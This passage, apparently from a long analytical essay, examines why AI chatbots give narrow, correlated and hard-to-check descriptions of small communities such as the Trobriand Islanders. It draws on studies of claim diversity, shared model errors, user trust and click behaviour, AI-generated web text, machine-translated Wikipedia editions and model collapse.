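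Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it consisted of wrong answers, which can vary more than right ones. Less variety among correct answers accounted for only 38 percent of the loss on one programming test, but 83 percent on a test of following instructions. With a barely observed community, developers would find it hard to separate the two kinds of loss, since they can't easily tell a mistake from a real difference between villages.

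The last cause is how software picks words from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes each probability p to p^(1/T) and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In Dennison's food example, the shares are 60 percent pizza, 30 percent pasta and 10 percent biryani. A temperature of 1 leaves these shares unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 78, 20 and 2 percent. Another common setting keeps only the most likely options that together reach some total, often 90 percent. Pizza and pasta together reach 90 percent, so biryani would never appear.

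Raising the temperature often isn't enough to undo this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose between equally likely options gave the same one in more than 94 percent of calls. Sometimes one option was over a million times as likely as another. Rewording the prompt does more. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that could be classified, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

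As the paper's title suggests, a model may still be able to describe a range of answers that it won't produce by chance. So the student might learn more by asking which accounts of the kula exist than by asking the same question ten times, but only if the model has learned more than one account.

### Counting distinct claims

Ten answers can use different words and still make the same claims. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) therefore measures epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of answers.

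Researchers combined 200 ways of asking for information, such as requesting an essay, with 155 topics. Some topics were general, such as democracy, and the others were people and events from 12 countries. The researchers gave every prompt to 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, once with retrieval and once without, which produced 1.7 million answers.

A language model then split the answers into 70 million separate claims, and another program grouped claims that imply each other. Grouping them by similarity would have been easier, but it can put a claim in the same group as its opposite. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a similarity of 0.94 to the same sentence with "not" added.

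The researchers scored each set of groups with Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is a group's share of all the claims. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which is higher when the claims are spread more evenly. Its exponential, D, is the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. Suppose a set of answers about the kula contains four distinct claims. If each makes up a quarter of the total, D is 4. If one makes up 85 percent and the others 5 percent each, D is about 1.8, so the answers are less varied than if they contained two equally common claims.

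A bigger sample usually contains a greater number of rare claims, so Wright and colleagues trimmed the samples to make them about equally complete before comparing them. They also ran up to 40 Google results for each topic through the same process, to see how varied the results of an ordinary search would be.

### More variety than before, but less than a search

Answers have become more varied since 2022 in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. But even GPT-5, the most varied model, scored an average of 2,621 for variety, compared with at least 3,110 for the search results. The search figure is a minimum because the sample of pages was less complete than the sample of models' answers.

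Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *The Rise of AI Search*. They ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found that, in every category, Google's AI answers were less varied than its ordinary search results. The AI answers also linked less often to little-visited sites, which would include a village newsletter.

These scores better reflect what many readers could learn between them than what any one reader learns, because almost nobody reads 40 search results or 200 chatbot answers about one topic. If a thousand students look up the same community, search is likely to expose them as a group to a wider range of claims than chatbots would, even if each student reads only one page.

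A claim also doesn't have to be true to count. The nonexistent clown's pineapple toy in Silva's experiment would have raised a model's score. Wright and colleagues found that larger models are less varied than smaller ones. Medium-sized models without retrieval scored about 910, while small ones scored 219 points higher and large ones 186 points lower. The researchers suggest that large models memorize more and so repeat themselves. But small models also make more mistakes, and each new mistake adds a claim. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so they can't tell these explanations apart. Mistakes are a less likely explanation for the rise over time, since newer models generally make fewer of them.

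Retrieval raised the average score from about 940 to 1,600, but it helped some countries' topics more than others. The United States, India, Russia, France and China were among those that gained most. Gains were larger where the search results were themselves more varied (a correlation of 0.73). Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, which may have put some countries at a disadvantage, and they gave the models only the top 20 results.

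Commercial systems can draw on far fewer pages. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that OpenAI's search tool cited a median of three sources. About 27 percent of its sources were encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10 percent for Google. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports that AI search engines tend to rely on the same few sources for niche subjects, although it tested only consumer topics. A student who asks two chatbots with search about the kula could easily get summaries of the same encyclopedia article.

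Wright and colleagues also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the main local language. The claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly better for five of the eight countries they could compare, and the local one significantly better for none. Some difference is unsurprising because the prompts were in English. Topic selection may have added to it, since each topic needed a reasonably good article on English Wikipedia but not on the local one, and a fuller article offers more claims to match. Even so, a student who asks in English about an event in another country is more likely to get the version told in English.

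The Wikipedia rule also means that every topic was well documented. One was "Indigenous peoples in Brazil", but none was a single small community. It's unclear what the method would find for the Trobriands. The models might all repeat the same few passages from Malinowski, which would give a very low score. Or they might fill the gaps with different invented details, which would give a misleadingly high one.

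### How much a second opinion is worth

Asking several sources helps most when their errors are unrelated, because the errors then tend to cancel out. The higher the correlation between the errors, r, the less they cancel.

Suppose n sources each estimate a number, and each source's error has variance σ². The average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent sources would have σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as good:

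m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten answers with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 count as only 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent answers. Adding more answers barely helps, since that number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

Researchers have measured r on several tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their judgments with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten models that graded other models' answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to ten answers in each case.

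| Task | Source | r | Ten answers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading answers | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Relating sentences | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Rough estimates, different models | *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Forecasts | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Rough estimates, same model again | *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.91 | 1.1 |

People share errors too, but usually fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so ten of them would count as between 2.7 and 5.3 independent forecasters.

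None of these tasks involves describing a community, and the formula strictly applies only to averaging numbers, so it is a rough guide to comparing paragraphs. Still, the order of the last two rows from *Shared Item-Level Error* makes sense. Switching to another model should help a little more than asking the same one again, but much less than a reader might expect from the number of companies offering models.

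Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Random guessing is a weak comparison, since people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers. But whatever the reason for the shared errors, a student who checks one chatbot's answer with another may get the same mistake again.

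### When agreement reflects the truth

Sources often agree because they are right. Every good encyclopedia, for example, gives Paris as the capital of France. If necklaces do travel one way round the islands and armbands the other, different chatbots should all give that account.

Agreement between models is some evidence that an answer is right, but in Kohli's study it was much weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges would have been. The majority answer was right 72 percent of the time overall, and 90.9 percent of the time when all nine models agreed. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when unanimous.

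Polling different models works particularly well in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that on competition problems it was 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than polling one model the same number of times. A likely reason is that calculations go wrong in different ways, so wrong answers seldom match.

Polling works less well on factual questions, because a mistake may appear in the text that all the models learned from. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no consistent gain in accuracy from polling on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.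 At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

The important question is how likely the chatbots would be to agree if the account were false. Suppose the student thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the textbook account of the kula is right, and that ten chatbots would agree on it 95 percent of the time if it were. If they would agree on it only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong, their agreement should raise the student's confidence to 92 percent. If they all learned it from Malinowski, they might agree 90 percent of the time even when it was wrong, and the student's confidence should rise only to 71 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

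One way to test whether models that agree are also right is to compare their answers with those of people who know the subject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified school students' mistakes in math tutoring sessions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the classification human raters had settled on. Someone who looked only at the agreement between models would have thought the classification was reliable. The same test for the Trobriands would compare the chatbots' shared claims with what islanders say, ideally including some claims known to be common mistakes in the literature.

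Another way is to trace where each answer comes from. Ten answers that all go back to *Argonauts* count as one source, even if they come from different companies' models. An account that agrees with Malinowski but doesn't rely on his book is much better evidence. Tracing is easier when the chatbot retrieves pages and cites them, though the pages may have copied from each other. It is much harder when the answer comes from what the model learned in training, since the model usually can't reliably identify the documents behind it.

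On some questions, though, agreement should make the student suspicious. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that models should aim for variety when conveying cultural knowledge, unlike in many other tasks. There may be one right answer about which way the necklaces travel, but islanders could well disagree about how long a man may decently keep one. If ten chatbots give the same answer to that second question, they have probably left out some islanders' views. Asking an islander would help more than asking another chatbot, although an islander who learned about the kula from relatives would be a more independent source than one who learned about it from a schoolbook based on Malinowski.

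## Why readers accept the descriptions

Most people who wonder about the kula have no islander to ask. Whether they believe a chatbot's account depends on where they look, whether they open a source, how they judge the answer and whether they would recognize a mistake.

### Where people ask

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49 percent used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information. Sixty percent said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so at least 11 percent of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot.

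Google can show an AI summary whether or not the reader wants one, and questions are especially likely to trigger it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Summaries appeared on 18 percent of their Google searches overall, but on 60 percent of those that began with a word like "who" or "why" and 53 percent of those with ten or more words. A student's search for "what happens when a Trobriand man receives a kula necklace" fits both categories. Summaries have probably become more common since March 2025. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded them on about 42 percent of searches in early 2026, though with different participants.

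Use is growing in other countries too. The Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Argentina, Japan and France. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI had risen from 18 to 34 percent in a year, and that looking for information had overtaken making images and text as the main use. It also found that 54 percent of people had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week.

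These figures show that many people get information this way, but not how many ask about other peoples. For *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), Cohere, a company that sells language models, asked 81 people to rate on a five-point scale whether they used AI to understand cultures other than their own. Sixty-three percent answered 3 or higher, but 3 is the midpoint of the scale. Cohere also recruited respondents through social media and research contacts, and half of them worked in technology or engineering.

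There is also little evidence yet that most people turn to a chatbot first. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent of people across dozens of countries use chatbots for news every week, and only 1 percent call them their main source. Among those who use them for news, 24 percent said one reason was that a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. News is a hard test, though, because chatbots compete with newspapers and broadcasters for the same readers, while they have hardly any competition in explaining life in the Trobriand Islands.

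### Whether they open a source

In Pew Research Center data, when a search page showed a summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing (26 percent of visits, compared with 16 percent).

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used the same data to test whether Google shows summaries mainly for questions that people would have dropped quickly anyway. After they accounted for how people worded their searches and how often each person usually clicked, summaries were still associated with fewer clicks, although the difference was smaller for longer searches.

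Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension and kept it for up to two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension blocked Google's summaries. On searches that would normally trigger a summary, this group clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results per search, while people who saw Google as usual clicked on 0.38. The summaries reduced clicks by 38 percent, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8 percent. Links inside the summaries didn't make up for the loss, since they drew only about 8 percent of all clicks. People who never saw the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

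*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who doesn't click on a search result may have found the answer on the results page, which search engineers call good abandonment. Someone who only wants to know which way the necklaces travel doesn't need to open a page. But a reader can be just as satisfied with a wrong answer, and the click data will look the same.

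Readers who stay on the results page also miss what they could have learned about a source by opening it. An islander's essay and a cruise company's page look very different, but a summary can merge them into one paragraph. The typical summary in Pew's data was 67 words long. *Argonauts* runs to more than 500 pages, and even a fair 67-word summary of it would have no room for disagreements between villages.

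*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that AI search diversified readers' collective attention in a trial on the *Washington Post*'s website in late 2024. Some of the 37,561 readers saw an AI answer above their search results, with links to up to five articles. This is good evidence that AI answers don't have to narrow what people read. But both groups searched only the *Post*'s articles, so the trial didn't test answers that draw on outside sources, such as cruise companies.

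### How they judge an answer

Readers who don't open a source have to judge the answer by its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects, and others were trivia. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from probabilities that chatbot users don't normally see, those the model assigned to possible answers.

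The study measured the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a score called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for the 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
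|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Academic | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Academic | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers received hardly any of it. Participants also greatly overestimated how often the models got the academic questions right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55 percent of them right and PaLM 2 got 50 percent. This makes the overestimate less damning, since anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high.

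For the other 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People believed an answer more when it began with "I am sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure", whichever model had written it. They also believed long explanations more than short ones. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. The extra words didn't help people spot mistakes. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave no reasons, a difference that could be due to chance.

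Deferring to the model was usually these readers' best option, so it would be unfair to call them gullible. On the academic questions, they kept the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's own answers to those questions were right in 39 percent of cases. All three models are old, and today's are right far more often, so deferring makes even more sense now on most subjects.

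A reader who can't judge an answer about a small community by its wording will rely on how accurate the chatbot has been before. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time on subjects the reader knows, but only 60 percent of the time on communities it has barely observed. Suppose also that 80 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones sound convincing. A convincing answer about such a community is then right 67 percent of the time, but a reader who assumes the usual 95 percent accuracy will put the chance at 96 percent. Nearly all of this gap comes from the reader's assumption about accuracy, so better judgment of prose would do little to close it.

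The conversational format may also make readers more likely to believe the descriptions. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites 2024 work by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at noticing inaccuracies in the conversation. It also cites a study in which several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". An invented custom can also sound reasonable, often more so than a real one, because real customs are full of exceptions that nobody would think to make up.

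### What checking achieves

Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which was closer to ordinary use because people could look things up. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. A button opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

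Participants varied widely in how much they checked. Eighty-two opened at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 never opened any. Those who trusted chatbots in general checked much less. Whether an answer was wrong made no detectable difference to how much people checked, so they weren't singling out the doubtful answers. Only 1 percent of the ordinary pages they opened came from links the chatbot had supplied. Low click rates on cited sources may therefore understate how much people check, although this study had a search button on every page, which surely encouraged checking.

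Opening ordinary websites didn't make people measurably more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results often mislead and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from those results. This makes the experiment a poor guide to checking in general, but a fairly good one to checking facts about a community whose few web pages all repeat one old mistake. Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy overall, but Yazan and colleagues found a significant improvement only when the first chatbot was already right.

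According to Yazan and colleagues, Aslett and colleagues found in five experiments that people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate them as true.

There is weak evidence that the chatbot's tone mattered as well. Half of the participants used a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When it was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high as for the neutral version, which would turn a 50 percent chance of agreement into 67 percent. But the warm version didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers, and its effect on agreement across all questions could have been due to chance.

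Participants who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answer about it. A student who has heard of the kula in a lecture, for example, may recognize the names and feel able to judge the rest. But participants rated their familiarity after reading the answer, so the answer itself may have made the topic feel familiar.

### Who would notice a mistake

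Readers who know the subject can sometimes skip all of this. One of Cohere's respondents, from Egypt, asked a chatbot what a wedding costs on average and got estimates that had nothing to do with actual costs. An Egyptian who has just paid for a wedding will see the error immediately, but a reader in Ohio who has no local prices to compare will accept the number.

For a large country, plenty of people can catch such errors, and there are newspapers, novels and films that contradict them. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about France and 10,000 ask about a small island community. One in five of those asking about France has lived there, but only one in a thousand of those asking about the island belongs to it. If both answers contain a mistake and half of the people who could spot it do, then 100,000 people notice the mistake about France and five notice the one about the island. If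 one in a hundred of them reports it, the developer receives 1,000 reports about France and most likely none about the island. (These numbers are also invented.)

Community members also can't correct a chatbot's errors about them if they never see its answers. A chatbot writes each answer for one reader, so members won't see the one a student in Leeds gets unless the student publishes it. Asking members to test a chatbot would help, as native speakers showed when they marked errors for *JuICE*, but it takes organization and money, and the smallest communities have few people to ask.

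None of these studies gave members and outsiders the same description and compared how much each group trusted it. The claim that members would trust it less is an inference from two separate findings. People with local knowledge find many errors in models' answers, and people who don't know a subject can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The inference seems safe for plain factual mistakes but is less safe for flattering or familiar stereotypes, which members might also accept, especially if they learned them at school.

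People don't always rely on what they know, either. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper on chatbots in museums, describes an earlier project in which software interpreted art museum visitors' emotions and showed them the results. Many visitors trusted the software over their own memory of what they had felt, even though its reliability was questionable.

Community members express doubts when researchers ask them. In Cohere's survey, 38 percent gave AI less than 5 out of 10 for how well it understood their culture, and 63 percent said it had violated their cultural norms at least once. Cohere doesn't report how many of these doubters also rely on AI to learn about other communities, and with these percentages it could be anywhere from almost none to all of them.

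The novelist Michael Crichton used the term "Gell-Mann amnesia" for what happens when newspaper readers find an article on their own field full of errors, then turn the page and believe the foreign news. If chatbot users behave the same way, an Egyptian who laughs at the wedding estimate may still accept the next answer, about the Trobriands.

### Distrust that doesn't change much

Most of the distrust of chatbots that surveys find comes from people who don't use them, and who are therefore less likely to read their descriptions. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 20 percent of people trusted news from AI chatbots, but the figure was 44 percent among users and 17 percent among everyone else. Gottfried and colleagues likewise found that most Americans who avoid chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons.

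Even among users, only 44 percent say they trust the source they are consulting. Using a source without trusting it can be reasonable when little depends on the answer. In the 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute found that half of those who come across AI search answers trust them, and that many people verify answers about health and politics through traditional sources. Questions about a distant people's customs rarely seem important enough to check. If the answer is wrong, the student might lose a mark, but most of the remaining harm falls on the islanders, who don't know about it.

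People also report checking sources more often than researchers have observed. In the same 2025 survey, a third of respondents said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers. If a third of people did this for even half of the summaries they saw, clicks would follow about 17 percent of summaries, but Pew measured 1 percent. Some of the gap must come from differences between the samples, since Pew studied only Americans and only Google. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 percent say they always or often click through to the original, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The Reuters Institute gives a figure of 4 percent, but as a share of all respondents, most of whom never use chatbots for news.

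In experiments with almost 5,000 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. But *If These Walls Could Talk* cites a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. It also cites an experiment in which participants, including medical experts, tended to prefer a model's answers to medical questions over doctors' answers when they didn't know who had written them.

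These findings may be compatible. People reading headlines may want a reporter who was there, while people who want advice may care more about knowledge and patience. Readers could treat a description of a community as either news or advice. Most chatbot users already know they are reading a machine's answer, and the label saying so disappears once somebody copies the paragraph into an essay. The label also applies equally to an answer about Paris and one about the Trobriands, so readers can't use it to decide which of the two to doubt.

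### Museums, schools and agencies

Reliance on language models by institutions could matter more than reliance by individuals, because a museum or government office lends its authority to whatever it repeats. Several museums already use language models with the public. Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, has offered a chatbot called *Deep Dive the Museum* since 2024. It answers questions about the collections, mostly in fairly long descriptions, and links to the museum's website. The collections include many Māori treasures, so this is the museum case closest to the problem of describing a living people. Visitors can check the answers by following the links, though they may follow them as little as Google's users do.

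Most of the other chatbots in *If These Walls Could Talk* play individuals who are long dead. At the Dalí Museum in Florida, visitors can pick up a lobster-shaped telephone and talk to an imitation of the painter. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York had a chatbot that answered as Natalie Potter, a socialite whose wedding dress was on display. Mistakes in these imitations may annoy historians, but few visitors will base their picture of a whole people on a chatbot playing one person.

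The National Gallery of Denmark was more cautious. Its chatbot, which played the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen, could draw only on source material the museum had selected. The museum was confident that the chatbot wouldn't invent anything, but it couldn't answer most of the questions visitors might ask, so the museum printed cards with questions it could answer. An art critic found its replies polite and profoundly bland. A chatbot limited to what Trobriand Islanders had approved would probably disappoint many visitors too, and the museum would have to accept that.

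*If These Walls Could Talk* proposes instead to give up on reliability and present such chatbots openly as fictional characters, with humor and satire. This might work for Dalí, but it would work much less well for a living community, because visitors would still form an impression of real people who had no part in writing the character.

Schools are a likely place for this kind of reliance, since teachers need short accounts of many peoples and have little time to write them. Silva prompted for lists and lesson plans of this kind as a test, so the responses show what a Brazilian teacher would have received but not what any school has taught.

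In April 2025, Britain's Home Office published an evaluation of AI tools it had tried out with officials who decide asylum claims. One tool searches and summarizes the department's notes on conditions in other countries, including how they treat minorities, which a claim can depend on. Because the tool draws on documents that officials have compiled, it is less likely to invent a custom than a chatbot that answers from training alone, but it can still leave out the only paragraph about a small group. An applicant who has lived in the country might notice the omission at once, but the person reading the summary is an official who has probably never lived there.

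## How generated descriptions return to the web, to later models and to the communities

Suppose the student posts the essay about the kula on a school blog. A crawler may copy it, and a developer may train the next model on the copy. Another chatbot may find the essay through a search and repeat it. An islander's grandchild who grew up in the capital, Port Moresby, may read it and believe it describes what the elders did. The chatbot's account is then part of the record it was drawn from, and it may even affect the people it describes.

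### How much of the web is generated

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 English pages from each of Common Crawl's 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the pages through software that looks for signs that AI wrote or substantially edited a text. It flagged about 1 percent of pages before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 10 percent in July 2026. Many pages in any snapshot are old, so the share among newer ones is higher. In the July 2026 snapshot, the software flagged 35 percent of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

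Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure using a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled websites from the Internet Archive and found that by mid-2025 about 35 percent of newly published English sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The match is partly coincidence, since their figure covers only new sites and the other covers everything published since late 2022. Both teams used detectors from Pangram, so they may share some errors.

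The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flags some human pages and misses some generated ones. Hardly anyone published AI text in 2021, so the pages it flagged from that year were mostly false alarms. If it still flags 1 percent of human pages and misses no generated ones, the true share in July 2026 was about 9 percent. Pew Research Center's methodology reports that a second Pangram detector gave the same verdict on 96 percent of 62,370 pages. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two detectors that each flagged a random 5 percent of pages would agree on about 90 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. If the two detectors flagged about the same number of pages, only about half of the pages flagged by at least one were flagged by both. The totals are therefore more reliable than the verdict on any single page. The 35 percent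 is also less certain than the 10 percent, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and the dated pages aren't a random sample.

Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors, and the one they chose made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. But they tested it on only 20 generated and 20 human texts in each range of lengths, and in five languages (English, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Spanish). These results are little evidence of how well it would work on Tok Pisin, one of Papua New Guinea's official languages, or on English written by people who grew up speaking Tok Pisin.

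Neither team measured how much of the text about small communities is generated. The share could well be higher than average, because a travel company can now add a page on every inhabited island for almost nothing, while the number of islanders with time to write hasn't changed. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in about 9 percent of .com pages in early 2026, compared with about 5 percent of .org pages and 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages.

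In Dolezal and colleagues' sample, generated pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were, and their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high. A description of a community in that tone is more likely to mention a feast than a quarrel over a garden. Pages overall were also more similar in months with more AI text, but AI text increased throughout the period, so anything else that changed steadily would also correlate with similarity.

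The researchers found no significant sign that AI text makes the web less accurate. Fifty people checked claims from the sites, and the share of claims that reliable evidence contradicted didn't rise with the amount of AI text. This is somewhat reassuring about dates and statistics, but the test would miss an invented custom from a small island. The checkers would find no reliable source confirming or contradicting it and choose "not enough evidence", and the researchers counted only contradicted claims as errors.

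These pages are in Common Crawl, so they are already part of the raw material for training. The filters described earlier may favor them, since texts received higher quality scores after a language model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia. A search tool can also retrieve a page soon after it appears, before any model has been trained on it, so one chatbot can quickly end up linking to another's invention as a source.

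### Wikipedias full of machine translation

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and machine translation lets people add articles in languages they can't read, as happened in the Greenlandic edition. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to the edition in two decades, according to the Wikimedia Language Committee's statement, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Most of the articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic, had to find and delete. In September 2025, the committee decided to close the edition because the nonsense could harm the language, nobody was there to maintain the site, and people in Greenland seemed to view it negatively. The committee moved the remaining content to the Incubator, where Wikimedia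 keeps editions that aren't ready.

Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. Wikipedia may be much of the text a crawler finds in a small language. A model trained on those pages would learn nonsense as Greenlandic, and someone could then use it to write more articles. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist in Norway who has warned about badly run Wikipedia editions for years, expects their faults to appear in models for these languages. That seems likely, but nobody appears to have measured how much the Greenlandic edition has worsened any model's Greenlandic.

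Larger languages have the problem too. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or to translate from another language's edition. Errors in one edition can therefore still spread to another. Since October 2026, all language editions have also warned users who paste in text with traces of a chatbot.

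These measures need people to enforce them. English Wikipedia has thousands of editors, but in Greenlandic the work fell to one administrator. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how Nawat, a small language spoken mainly in El Salvador, found contributors. Its trial edition was in the Incubator for 16 years, and for many of those years nobody worked on it. A group then revived it by recruiting and training contributors, and it became an official Wikipedia in January 2026. So a small language can have a working edition if enough people want one and somebody teaches them to run it.

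Anyone who reads Greenlandic could see at once that the Greenlandic articles were nonsense. A generated English article about Trobriand gardens would read well even if it were wrong, and only someone who knew the gardens could spot the errors.

### How a practice drops out

Model collapse, a term Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, in models trained on the output of earlier models. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) reproduces one of their examples, in which each version of a small model learned from text written by the previous version. Every version continued the same passage about medieval church towers. The original model wrote about architecture, with some confusion over dates. The ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

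The jackrabbits are memorable, but a developer would notice them. The loss that comes earlier is harder to see. Suppose that 2 percent of what a model writes about a community mentions a certain practice, such as a way of settling quarrels. The next model learns about the community from 50 of those documents. The chance that none of them mentions the practice is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

So in about a third of such cases, the next model learns nothing about the practice. If later models learn only from that model's output, the practice can't return unless one of them generates it by chance, which is unlikely.

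If the practice survives, it can still disappear in the next round, with a probability that depends on its new frequency. The chance that it has disappeared is 53 percent after two rounds and more than 80 percent after ten. This happens even though the models in this example aren't biased against the practice. Its average share over many repetitions stays at 2 percent, because in a few of them it becomes much more common. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, and it is strongest in small populations. With 500 documents instead of 50, the chance of losing the practice in one round falls to about 1 in 24,000. A rare custom is therefore much more likely to disappear if it belongs to a barely observed community than if it is French.

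Real chatbots also favor the most likely answer, as in the pizza and biryani example. If a model has learned two accounts with probabilities of 98 and 2 percent, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes the rarer one appear only about once in 2,400 answers.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Unlike models, people can look for information that is missing. Peterson examines when they would do so, and defines knowledge collapse as the progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and worth having.

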